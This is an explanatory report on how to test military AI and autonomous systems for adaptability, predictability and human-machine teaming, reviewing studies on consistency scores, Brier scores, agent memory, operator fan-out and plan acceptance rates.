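*Quantitative Adaptation Analytics for Assessing Dynamic Systems of Systems* (Gauthier, Miner and colleagues, 2015), a Sandia National Laboratories report, lists 15 measures of adaptability, such as mobility, modularity and spare capacity. A planner picks the measures that suit the problem and combines them into an index, which can rank designs for the same purpose but has no meaning as an absolute number. Gauthier and colleagues also cover re-tasking, in which one system takes over another's role. They count a function as available if any suitable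 combination of systems can perform it, so a force whose escort vehicles could also deliver fuel would score higher than one in which each vehicle has a single job.

They tested the index on 1,000 simulated deployments of an outpost that supplied patrol bases under attack. They then paired deployments from the best quarter of the results with deployments from the worst quarter that had faced similar demands and damage. In 39 of the 42 pairs, the better performer had the higher index. Two features of the test weaken this result. Comparing the best quarter with the worst makes the two groups easier to tell apart, and the index included the number of failed fuel deliveries during the simulation, which is nearly a measure of failure itself. A planner choosing between designs on paper would not have that number.

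Design-stage measures also count options that a system may never use. The aircraft in Scenario Zero could presumably have flown around the missiles or turned back, so an index of their possible routes would have been high, but the agent still sent each aircraft to be shot down. Option counts are better suited to fleets and equipment that people will reorganise. Gauthier and colleagues intend theirs for this use, since they exclude adaptation in real time.

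### Newer tests of adaptation

The agents in the SAIL-ON and L2M tests date from 2018 to 2023, and many were small programs that learned one game or simulator at a time. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how quickly a current AI system would adapt. The testing methods are less dated, and in 2025 Holder and colleagues were still presenting the SAIL-ON design as the way to evaluate adaptation to sudden change.

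*Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* introduces CRUX, a project in which 17 researchers test the most capable AI models on long, messy tasks in real settings, such as building and releasing a product. Surprises arise in such work without testers planning them, which makes it more realistic than a game with one altered rule. But unless testers introduce a known change at a known moment, they can't compare performance before and after it. A model that finishes the task may have adapted well or may have met nothing unexpected. Testers of a military system would need both open-ended tasks and trials with a planned change.

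### Changes nobody imagined, and systems that keep changing

All such tests are limited to changes that testers can imagine, but the changes that matter most in war may be ones nobody imagined. Chadwick and colleagues themselves cite NATO's 1999 air campaign against Serbia. Serbian forces were better equipped than expected, their air defences forced allied aircraft to fly so high that finding targets became difficult, and they controlled radar emissions in unexpected ways when using missiles. Pilots had to deal with all of this at once, in bad weather, whereas a SAIL-ON trial contains only one change. Pinto and colleagues also assume that agents know this limit in advance, but a system in war would have no such assurance.

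The standard reply is that a change only has to surprise the agent and its designers, not the tester. If an agent copes with many hidden changes of all eight types, it probably has some general ability to adapt, just as a student who solves unseen problems probably understands the subject. Gauthier and colleagues suggest another partial remedy, which is to remove or degrade functions at random. For example, testers can take away a truck's map and see what it does, without having to imagine how the map might be lost.

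These replies support a modest claim about changes similar to those in the test. They also depend on keeping the changes secret, which Holder and colleagues admit makes results hard for outside reviewers to verify. Secrecy also limits what designers can learn. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues knew that their agent had done badly on hard new classes of object or action, but not what those changes were. But once testers reveal a change, they can't use it to surprise the same designers again.

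The other objection is that a system that adapts may become harder to predict. There is some evidence for this even in simple games. When Goel and colleagues changed the rules for trading, one of their agents took an average of about 351,000 steps to adapt, with a standard deviation of about 237,000 across ten runs. Two copies of the same truck might likewise take very different amounts of time to adapt to the same closed bridge, so a commander could not rely on either to adapt by a given time.

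But the predictability of a system that never adapts is of little use. Anyone who knew about the longer-range missiles could have forecast what would happen to each aircraft in Scenario Zero. A commander usually needs to forecast whether the water will arrive, and that may be easier with a truck that can find a ford, even if nobody can predict its route. Designers can also limit what a system may change about itself, or let it learn only between missions so that testers can examine each new version. These restrictions reduce flexibility somewhat during the mission, and they don't solve the problem of predicting how a system will behave when it has learned something since its last test.

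## Measuring predictability with repeated trials and forecasts

A commander who asks whether the water truck is predictable could mean three things. She may want to know whether the truck would do the same thing if it repeated yesterday's run under the same conditions. She may want to know whether a statistical model built from past runs can forecast success on a road the truck has never driven. Or she may want to know whether her dispatcher can make that forecast with a map and a weather report in the few minutes before the truck leaves.

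The answers can differ for the same truck. Suppose its software always makes the same decision from the same camera images, but the truck stops for good whenever tree shadows cross the road at a certain angle. Repeated runs in the same light all end the same way. A model with access to the camera images might identify shadows as the cause. The dispatcher has only the weather report, so the stops seem to her to happen for no reason.

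### Definitions of predictability

*Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) defines predictability as the degree to which someone can say what an AI system will do. The definition covers successes as well as failures, because it depends on whether people could have foreseen the outcome at deployment. For example, a truck might deliver its water on time by driving through a hospital courtyard. Taddeo and colleagues argue that such formally correct but unwanted outcomes could occur even if the designers had made no mistakes.

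*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), pairs predictability with understandability. An AI system should do what people expect, for reasons they can follow. A dispatcher may know that a truck always fails in fog without knowing why. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a later summary of the institute's work, describes both qualities as neither static nor universally measurable, since they depend partly on the surroundings and on how well the people involved can understand the system. A truck therefore has no single predictability figure, but testers can still measure how well a particular dispatcher forecasts its runs in stated conditions.

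The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect victims of war, is mainly concerned with the effects of autonomous weapons. SafeGround's *Stay In Command ICRC perspective* (2021) explains that the user does not choose the specific target or know exactly when and where the weapon will strike, so the consequences are always somewhat unpredictable, even if nothing malfunctions. Machine learning can make them even less predictable if people do not properly understand the software or if it changes over time.

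A system's effects can be more predictable than its behaviour. If a missile could strike any one of five tanks in an empty desert, its operators cannot predict which tank it will hit, but they can predict that it will not hit a civilian vehicle. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by researchers in Valencia, Cambridge and elsewhere, focuses on forecasting results such as success or safety. It argues that anticipating every step is impractical and may be undesirable, because people often use AI to produce things they could not have produced themselves.

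Scharre (2016) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that to control an autonomous system, an operator must be able to predict how it will behave in its surroundings, including the conditions in which it will fail, and correct it when it goes wrong. Accurate forecasts matter more when the operator has less time to make corrections.

### Repeating the same test

The simplest measurement is to run one task several times and see whether the result changes. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, turn this into a score. If p is the share of runs of one task that succeed, then

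outcome consistency = the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task that always succeeds or always fails has a consistency of 1, and a task that succeeds half the time has a consistency of 0. Suppose one truck always succeeds on five routes and always fails on five others, while a second truck has an even chance of success on every run of all ten. Both succeed on about 50% of runs, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second has a consistency of 0. A dispatcher who knows the first truck's record can avoid the routes where it fails.

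Measured consistency depends on the number of runs. With five runs per route, the second truck would score 0.2 on average although its true consistency is 0, because five runs cannot split evenly and some routes will produce five identical results by luck. A score from five runs is therefore not comparable with one from fifty.

Rabanser and colleagues also compare the actions an agent takes during each run. One score compares how often each type of action occurs in different runs. Another compares the order of the actions by counting the changes needed to convert one sequence into the other. Two runs with the same six turns in a different order match on the first score but not on the second. The order matters to a friendly patrol that expects to meet the truck at a crossroads, though it may not matter to the outpost waiting for water.

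They tested 15 AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 research and file-handling tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Each model attempted each task five times. Where a model had a setting for randomness, they set it to zero, but the results still varied. One cause is that rounding differs slightly with the order in which a computer adds numbers, and that order can depend on how busy the server is.

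Consistency was low for all the models, including the newest, and models often failed tasks they had solved on another attempt. They chose similar types of action each time but varied the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models can solve a task in more ways. The formula may also be partly responsible, because a model's consistency score can fall even as the model improves. A weak model that fails a task five times out of five scores 1, while a stronger model that solves it three times out of five scores 0.04.

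These were office tasks on a computer, where testers can restore the starting conditions almost exactly. On a test range, the light and the mud change between runs, so differences in results come partly from the truck and partly from conditions that nobody recorded. Testers can separate the two to some extent by recording everything the truck's sensors receive on one run and replaying it to the software. If the software's decisions change, the cause is inside the truck. But once a decision changes, the recording no longer shows what the truck would have seen next.

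Results can also vary because of the evaluation itself. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that rankings of agents can change with the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the judge. It recommends splitting the total variation into components to check whether one agent is better than another or merely suits the sampled tasks.

### The Brier score

To score forecasts, testers have someone write down a probability of success before each mission, and compare it with the outcome, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The Brier score is the average squared difference:

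Brier score = the average of (forecast − outcome)²

Lower is better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. (Rabanser and colleagues subtract the score from 1, so in their results higher is better.)

Suppose System A succeeds in 90% of its missions, and its failures follow no pattern that anyone can find. The best available forecast is 90% every time. It misses by 0.1 on the successes and by 0.9 on the failures:

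0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.009 + 0.081 = 0.09

System B succeeds in only 80% of its missions, but it always fails in fog and never in clear air, and the operator can see the fog before the mission starts. If she forecasts a 100% chance of success in clear air and 0% in fog, she scores 0. System B is less reliable than System A but more predictable.

| System | Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
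| A | 90% every time | 0.09 |
| A | 100% every time | 0.10 |
| B | 80% every time | 0.16 |
| B | 95% in clear air, 30% in fog | 0.02 |
| B | 100% in clear air, 0% in fog | 0 |

The third row shows that System B is more predictable than System A only to someone who takes fog into account. An operator who knows System B's overall success rate but ignores the weather scores 0.16, which is worse than the best score for System A.

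Forecasts are perfectly calibrated when events given a probability of 80%, for example, happen 80% of the time. To measure calibration, testers group similar forecasts and compare the average forecast in each group with the share of missions that succeeded. They measure discrimination separately, by taking every pair of one success and one failure and counting how often the success had the higher forecast. If an operator forecasts 80% for every mission and 80% of them succeed, her forecasts have perfect calibration but no discrimination, so they cannot help her choose which missions to cancel. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination.

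The better system for a commander depends on whether the water delivery can wait. In 100 missions, 20 of them in fog, System A would deliver about 90 times. With System B, the commander could send the 80 missions without fog, which would all succeed, and hold the other 20 until the fog lifts. If the outpost will run out of water before then, System B is useless to it, while System A still has a 90% chance of delivering.

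*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* also distinguishes forecasts for single cases from forecasts for batches. Which of the two systems is more predictable can change when the commander plans a month at a time. If System A's failures are independent, 100 missions will usually produce between 84 and 96 deliveries. If System B is used whatever the weather, it could make 95 deliveries in a dry month and 60 in a foggy one, so planning the month's water supply requires a long-range weather forecast.

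The score has two weaknesses that matter for weapons. A system that always fails is perfectly predictable and gets a perfect score of 0, so *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* recommends that developers weigh predictability against success. A high success rate also lowers the score, even if the forecaster has no skill. If a system succeeds 99% of the time and fails at random, a constant forecast of 99% scores about 0.01. Testers should therefore compare each forecaster with a constant forecast of the overall success rate. By that standard, even the best forecaster of System A has no skill, while the one who uses the fog to forecast System B lowers the score from 0.16 to 0.

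Rare disasters barely affect the score. Suppose a gun fires on its own side in one engagement out of a thousand. A forecaster who always gives a safe outcome a probability of 99.9% scores 0.000999, and one who always gives it 100% scores 0.001. Squared error gives a friendly-fire death the same weight as any other failure, and such deaths are too rare to change the average much. Rabanser and colleagues similarly keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide severe but infrequent harm.

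### Forecasts by models, by the system and by people

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* defines a system's unpredictability as the lowest average error that any forecaster in a stated class could achieve with a stated amount of data and computing power. A system may therefore become more predictable without changing, if forecasters get better information or methods. A system with no randomness is perfectly predictable in principle, but finding the rule it follows may take more computing power than anyone has.

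The paper illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving cars that each succeed on 62.5% of journeys. One car's failures depend almost entirely on how winding the road is, and another's on how foggy it is, so a simple formula using just that one factor forecasts each car's failures well. For two more cars, the formula needs both factors. The last two have failures scattered across the chart, and a simple formula helps little even with both factors.

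If a car's failures follow a pattern, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* proposes working out its "validity envelope", the conditions in which forecasters can confidently expect it to work. Makers specify an operating envelope for a similar purpose, but a validity envelope comes from forecasts that testers have checked against results. An army could then use a truck that is far from robust, provided it stays inside its validity envelope.

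Testers have to check a forecasting model on conditions that were not in its data. A model built from runs in one valley may do well on more runs there because it has learned which bends are difficult. Testing it on runs from a second valley, all of which were kept out of its data, is harder and more useful.

The system can also forecast its own success. In an experiment by Rabanser and colleagues, each agent rated its confidence after finishing a task. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated than older ones, and Anthropic's Claude models were particularly well calibrated. Discrimination, meaning how well the ratings separated successes from failures, improved on the customer-service tasks but not on the research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. So a model could estimate its overall success rate accurately and still be poor at identifying which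 tasks it had failed.

Because the agents gave their ratings after the work, the experiment did not show whether they could forecast success beforehand. A later rating is useful for an intelligence summary, which an analyst can check before anyone acts on it, but not for deciding whether to launch a missile, because the rating would come after the launch.

Errors in marking also affected the results. Other researchers had found mistakes, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the original 50 customer-service tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues compared results with and without those tasks. Removing them improved predictability more noticeably than it improved the other qualities, because an agent that is confident and correct looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. In a field trial, an umpire who recorded a truck's sensible detour as a failure would likewise make its calibration look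 worse.

Much less of this evidence concerns people. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* mentions research on how well people anticipate a chatbot's errors, and on whether language models fail where people expect them to. But unlike a chatbot user, a dispatcher under fire cannot take her time or ask again. To measure directly how well she predicts the system's performance, evaluators can have her write down a probability before every trial, with only the information and time she would have in the field, and compare her score with a model's.

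Suppose the overall success rate gives a score of 0.16, a model using weather and route data gets 0.02, and the dispatcher gets 0.12. The information needed for a good forecast exists, but she either does not receive it or does not know how to use it, and a fog warning on her screen might help more than new software in the truck. Combined with repeated trials, the two forecasts can suggest where the problem lies:

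| Repeated runs | Model's forecasts | Dispatcher's forecasts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same result | Good | Poor | She lacks information or training |
| Same result | Poor | Poor | Some condition that matters is missing from the model, or the model is too simple |
| Different results | Poor | Poor | The truck's behaviour varies, or the conditions were not really the same |

A dispatcher who forecasts the truck's performance well may still make bad decisions, because she may ignore her doubts when a convoy is waiting. Evaluators therefore need to measure her reliance on the truck separately.

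### Many steps and a memory

An image recogniser makes one decision when it labels a photograph, but an AI agent planning a supply operation may make dozens as it searches databases, drafts and revises a plan, and passes parts of the work to other agents. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, which will use AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) explain that variation measured for a single output behaves differently over a chain of steps, because each output becomes part of the next input and a small early difference can change everything after it.

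Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability 0.99, the steps are independent, and a single error makes the task fail. The probability of success over n steps is then 0.99ⁿ. The table shows the best possible Brier score for a forecaster who cannot tell which runs will fail.

| Steps | Probability of success | Best Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.09 |
| 50 | 61% | 0.24 |

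At 50 steps the forecaster scores almost as badly as it would on a coin toss (0.25), even though each step is highly predictable. Real agents may do better because they can notice and correct a mistake, or worse because one mistake makes others more likely.

Fifty steps from one run are weaker evidence than 50 separate trials, as are 50 missions run in batches. Analysts should count each run as one trial and record the agent's actions as well as the result, because an agent can reach an acceptable result after taking an unsafe action.

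Results can vary without anyone having made an error. In one of Richard and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, two headquarters staffs give the same problem to the same planning system and receive different plans. Officers can judge each plan on its merits, but to judge the system they need to know how much its plans and the time it takes to produce them vary. Two neighbouring units could be in trouble if each assumes the other has the same plan, even if both plans are good.

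Memory adds a slower kind of variation, because an agent that remembers past missions differs somewhat from the system that testers examined, even if its software version is unchanged. For example, a truck that once mistook a parked tractor for an ambush might avoid that road for weeks, while an identical truck keeps using it. Richard and colleagues describe a maritime surveillance system that passes its picture of the sea from one watch to the next. It stores its inferences and sensor observations together without marking which is which, so the incoming officer cannot tell how much to trust any given contact.

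If an agent keeps its memory between runs, each run can affect the next, so the trials are not independent. Wiping the memory before each run fixes this, but the results then describe the agent only as it is on its first day in service. Richard and colleagues recommend holding the memory fixed across a set of repeated runs, and measuring the variation separately for each type of scenario and each state of the memory. For example, testers might save the truck's memory when the truck is new, after a week and after a month, and restore one of these copies before every run. With 20 scenarios and five runs of each, three memories would take 300 runs, and the results would still not cover a truck that had spent the month under fire.

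Permanently freezing a surveillance system's memory would keep its test results valid but make it of little use, because it could not remember the previous day's contacts. Richard and colleagues instead propose monitoring agents in service for departures from the measured variation, setting an expiry date for test evidence, and making someone responsible for renewing it. Their conclusions come from a review of 240 testing practices, not from trials of their own. They find that current methods could support a claim that variation stays within stated limits for a particular role, but not a claim that the whole system is predictable.

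### Surprising the enemy

Soldiers try hard to be unpredictable, because if a water truck takes the same road at the same hour every day, the enemy will mine the road. This aim seems at first to conflict with that of the ICRC, which wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons.

The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* recommends prohibiting systems whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, notably because such weapons would be indiscriminate. The ICRC (2026) now refers to a weapon's "functioning and effects", which, read literally, is a stricter requirement. The ICRC argues for acting before such weapons are widespread, as states did when they banned blinding lasers. When the recommendation first appeared, Scharre told Defense One (2021) that if it gained support, the debate would turn to what counts as an unpredictable weapon. The recommendation contains no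 score or threshold, so its scope depends largely on how "sufficiently" is interpreted.

Much of the conflict disappears once we specify who is forecasting. Suppose the truck's software picks one of four roads at random each morning and sends its choice to the dispatcher in code. The dispatcher then knows the route, while an enemy who knows all four roads has only a 25% chance of guessing it. If the roads are equally passable, the random choice does not affect her forecast of whether the water will arrive. A lawyer can also check in advance that none of the roads runs through a hospital courtyard.

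The dispatcher may not even need to know the road. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that as machines become more autonomous, people should command them the way many Western armies aim to command human subordinates, by giving a purpose and limits instead of controlling each action. A commander could then accept surprises in how a machine does its job, provided it stays within the limits. Friendly units might still need to know where it is, if only to avoid shooting at it.

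This answer works less well when the surprises come from learning, because a lawyer who can inspect four roads in advance cannot inspect a tactic that the machine has not yet learned. She can still review the limits on its behaviour, such as a fixed area, a time window and a list of permitted targets, and testers can try to make the machine break them. If the limits hold and everything inside them is lawful, she may not need to foresee the tactic. But some legal limits are hard to write into software. For example, a strike on a permitted target may be lawful at midnight but unlawful at noon, when the street is full of people.

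People also disagree about whether forecasting is enough without explanation. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), a commentary by a lawyer, asks whether an AI process can count as discriminating between lawful and unlawful targets if nobody can explain its outcome. System B's operator forecasts every failure correctly, but she may not know why the system fails in fog. If the cause is low contrast, the system will also fail in dust, and without understanding the cause she will not forecast its first failure in a sandstorm. Still, a tested forecast may be a better guide than a convincing but untested explanation, at least in conditions like those of the trials.

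According to Spazian and colleagues, it may not be possible to hold people responsible for harm from a technical problem that they could not specifically have anticipated. Yet all autonomous systems fail at some point, so anyone who uses one could arguably anticipate some harm from random failures, without knowing when or how it will happen. A commander who fires 100 weapons with System A's record knows that about ten will go wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends largely on what those ten do. There would be little legal objection if they fell harmlessly into the sea, but a Brier score of 0.09 would be no defence if they struck whatever was nearest.

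An enemy can also forecast a system's failures. He can see fog as well as System B's operator can, and if he links it to the system's failures, he may try laying smoke. Scharre lists enemy manipulation of a weapon's behaviour among the possible causes of mass friendly fire. System A's random failures have no pattern for an enemy to exploit, so it might be the safer choice in a war, even though its own side can forecast them less well. Testers could measure how well an enemy might forecast failures by giving a second team only what an enemy could observe and scoring its forecasts alongside the operator's. The army wants the operator's forecasts to be accurate (a low score) and the enemy team's to be inaccurate (a high score). A real enemy would have months to watch and might capture a truck, so a high score for the enemy team is weaker evidence than a low one.

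## Measuring human-machine teams in controlled experiments

A dispatcher who can predict when the water truck will fail helps the mission only if she acts on her predictions. She might approve a bad route because she is watching another truck, or reject a good one because the truck got stuck there last week. To study such decisions, experimenters give people and machines a joint task, usually in a simulator, and record what the people notice and do, as well as whether the task succeeds.

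### What mission results leave out

In the IDA briefing *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021) say that the members of a human-machine team must share a goal, coordinate their actions and each affect the situation. By this definition, a soldier and a robot that search opposite halves of a village without coordinating are not a team, and a robot that acts only on direct instructions is a tool rather than a team member.

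The briefing sorts measures into three groups. Capability covers what team members bring to the mission, such as clear roles and compatible knowledge of the plan. Interaction covers how they work together during the mission, including what each knows about the situation and how often one steps in to correct another. Performance covers results, such as whether the team succeeded and how long it took. Wojton and colleagues want testers to measure both the team and each member, because a person or machine can perform badly without the mission failing.

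They argue that mission outcomes alone cannot reveal a team's vulnerabilities. For example, suppose two hypothetical teams, each with a truck and a dispatcher, both deliver water on 90% of missions. In the first, the truck picks a good route 90% of the time and the dispatcher approves every route. In the second, the truck picks a good route 70% of the time, but the dispatcher catches two-thirds of the bad routes and replaces them with good ones, which raises the share of good routes to 90%. The table shows what happens when conditions change, assuming the second dispatcher still catches two-thirds of the bad routes whenever she has time to check.

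| Conditions | First team | Second team |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary missions | 90% | 90% |
| Jamming cuts the truck's good routes to 50% | 50% | 83% |
| The dispatcher is too busy to check routes | 90% | 70% |

Testers could find both weaknesses from mission results, but only if they thought to run missions with jamming and missions with an overloaded dispatcher. A record of which bad routes each dispatcher approved would point to both weaknesses after the ordinary missions.

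Wojton and colleagues also state that their framework lets testers judge whether a team is effective in general, not only on the task they observed. This claim is too strong because the briefing contains no trial results and sets no thresholds, although it defines about 25 measures for the team alone, all drawn from earlier research. A dispatcher who checks routes carefully in an afternoon test may still approve them without checking at three in the morning.

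### The main measures

| Measure | Meaning | How experimenters obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Team gain | The team's performance minus that of the human alone or the machine alone, whichever is better | Run the same task all three ways |
| Situation awareness | Perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next | Pause the simulation and ask questions with known answers |
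| Workload | The share of a person's mental or physical resources that the task takes up | A questionnaire, or performance on a second task such as mental arithmetic |
| Trust | The attitude that a machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose | A questionnaire |
| Calibrated reliance | Accepting the machine's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong | Include wrong outputs on purpose and count both kinds of decision |
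| Intervention time | The time from the start of a machine's error until a person corrects it | Compare the machine's log with the person's actions |
| Neglect tolerance | How long a machine can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level | Leave it alone and time it |

The engineer Mica Endsley defined situation awareness as having three levels. A dispatcher has the first level if she sees that her truck has slowed down, the second if she understands that it has reached a flooded ford, and the third if she expects it to turn back and run short of fuel.

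Trust and reliance are different, since a dispatcher who distrusts an autonomous truck may still accept its route because she has no time to plan another. To describe her reliance, testers need both the share of good routes she accepts and the share of bad routes she rejects. If she approves every route, the first rate is 100% and the second is 0%, so the first alone would make her look perfect.

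Wojton and colleagues cite research in which some interventions by people improved a human-machine team's performance, but too many harmed it. Testers should time an intervention from the moment the machine goes wrong, because timing it from an alarm leaves out how long the person would need to notice the error without one. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, an experiment with four simulated reconnaissance drones, participants could take pictures by hand if they believed that a drone had missed a target. The time between the target coming into view and such a picture would give an intervention time that includes noticing the miss.

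### How many vehicles one person can manage

Armies hope that one operator will be able to supervise several vehicles. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number that a person can effectively operate at once the fan-out. They calculate it from neglect tolerance (NT) and interaction effort (IE), which in the simplest case is the time a person has to spend on a robot whenever it needs her:

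attention demand = IE / (IE + NT)

fan-out = 1 / attention demand = (IE + NT) / IE

Suppose each truck can safely drive for 90 seconds unattended and then needs 30 seconds of the dispatcher's attention. Each truck takes up 30 / 120, or a quarter, of her time, so the fan-out is four. After attending to the first truck, she spends 90 seconds on the other three and returns to the first just as its unattended time runs out. An ordinary car can safely go almost no time unattended, so its fan-out is about one.

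*Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) replaced neglect tolerance with activity time, the time a robot makes progress after each command, and divided it by interaction time to get the fan-out. Suppose a dispatcher looks after four trucks and spends 30 seconds instructing each one. If a truck keeps driving while she instructs it, its activity time is 120 seconds and the fan-out is still four. If it stops and waits for her, its activity time is 90 seconds and the fan-out is three, because on average only three of her four trucks are moving.

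The formula also assumes that the trucks need her one at a time. Suppose instead that the 90 and 30 seconds are averages, that the actual times vary at random (following exponential distributions), and that each truck that needs her stops until she has dealt with it. A standard queueing calculation then gives an average of 2.4 of the four trucks moving, because some have to wait while she helps another. In an ambush all four might need her at once, and the last would wait 90 seconds before she looked at it.

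Interaction effort tends to rise with the number of robots. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. The first two take longer when there are more robots. If managing several trucks raises the dispatcher's interaction effort from 30 seconds to 45, the formula gives three trucks instead of four.

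Olsen and Wood tested their equation with simulated robots that searched a maze for ten targets. In each competition, eight people ran eight races each, with 18 robots available. The simplest robots drove straight ahead until they hit something. "Bouncing" robots could get around small obstacles, and "planning" robots could see nearby obstacles and plan a path past them. The table shows the average number of robots one person kept active.

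| Robot | Obstacles in 35% of the maze | Obstacles in 22% | 35%, with a smaller display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bouncing | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Planning | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

One person could keep nine planning robots going in an open maze but only five in a more cluttered one, so a fan-out figure is hard to interpret without a description of the task. The smaller display, which forced people to scroll, also lowered every figure. Because all three robots had the same controls, Olsen and Wood expected them to require about equal interaction effort. With the larger display, they found no statistically significant difference in effort, which supports the equation. However, a test with eight people could easily miss a modest difference. With the smaller display, the simple robots took more effort than the other two.

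A high fan-out can also be a sign of poor performance. When Olsen and Wood tripled the speed of the simple robots, fan-out fell from 2.54 to 0.89, because faster robots ran into obstacles sooner. An army could therefore raise the fan-out of its trucks by slowing them down. Olsen and Goodrich recommend also measuring how well the task is done.

Timing a robot on its own overestimates how long people will leave it alone. At first, Olsen and Wood placed robots at random in the maze and measured how long the robots kept making progress. When people operated the robots, they stepped in earlier because they saw a dead end ahead or did not trust the robot to get around an obstacle. The simulated robots never crashed, so people would probably intervene even sooner with real ones.

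*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* reports a test with eight military drone operators, who had between four and eight years of experience. The test compared teams of three operators controlling three aircraft with single operators who controlled three aircraft using a software toolkit. The teams missed 1% of vehicles entering or leaving the area, and the single operators missed 3%. But the teams reported the same vehicle more than once in 25% of cases, compared with 8% for the single operators, and took 13 minutes to get the mission running steadily, compared with 3.5 minutes. One person with the toolkit could therefore manage three aircraft, but the test does not show how much the toolkit helped, because the number of people changed at the same time.

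### Accepting and rejecting a machine's plans

An operator with several vehicles may spend most of her time judging plans that software has drawn up. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) had participants direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles with the help of a software agent, which recommended a first and a second plan for each mission. In three out of eight missions, the first plan was wrong because of outside information such as the commander's intent.

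Each participant did eight missions with each of three displays. One showed only the plans, another added the agent's reasoning, and the third also showed what the agent was uncertain about, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science organisation, gives the resulting rates. The last column combines them, weighted by the experiment's mix of five right recommendations to three wrong ones.

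| Display | Accepted the first plan when it was right | Rejected it when it was wrong | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Showing the uncertainty hardly changed how often people accepted good plans, but it raised the rate at which they rejected bad ones by 14 percentage points. Neither workload nor response time increased. Accepting every first plan would have been right in five missions out of eight, or 62.5%, so people improved on the agent's own choices with all three displays.

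They might not improve on a better agent. If the first plan is right with probability a, and people accept and reject at the rates in the bottom row, then

correct decisions = 0.89a + 0.81(1 − a) = 0.81 + 0.08a

This equals a when a is about 0.88. With an agent that is right 95% of the time, these people would make the correct decision in about 89% of missions, and would do better to accept everything. The calculation assumes that their habits stay the same, but people would probably learn to accept more from an agent that was rarely wrong, and might stop checking it.

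More information does not always help. Bhaskara reviewed five studies and found no clear answer to how much information an agent should show, or what kind. In one, by Wright and colleagues, participants guided a convoy through a simulated city while an agent suggested route changes. Participants accepted fewer bad suggestions when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog. That improvement disappeared when the agent also said how old its information was, possibly because participants did not know how to interpret an hour-old report. In another study, by Selkowitz and colleagues, participants understood a robot's situation best when they could see its reasoning and predicted outcomes, but also showing its uncertainty removed the advantage.

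### Teams that do worse than one member alone

In the calculation above, people improve on a weak machine and hold back a strong one. The same pattern appears across many experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The analysis uses Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores.

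The human-machine combinations had a g of +0.64 compared with people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination did better than about 74% of people working alone. The average team gain was negative, with a g of −0.23 compared with the better of the person or machine alone.

The result depended heavily on which member was better. Where people were better than the AI, g was +0.46, and where the AI was better it was −0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design and an AI of the same accuracy on different tasks:

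| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together | Team gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | −4 points |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the combinations they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as the dispatcher does when she approves a route.

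Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, but a newer analysis of generative AI found similar results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and read the literature and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. Human-AI combinations again did better than people alone (g = +0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Errors by the AI agents could affect both figures, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

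Combinations of people and AI did better when they divided the work. That suggests giving the truck the parts of route planning it does better and leaving the rest to the dispatcher, although the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. Explanations had no significant effect in the first analysis but were associated with larger improvements over people alone in the second.

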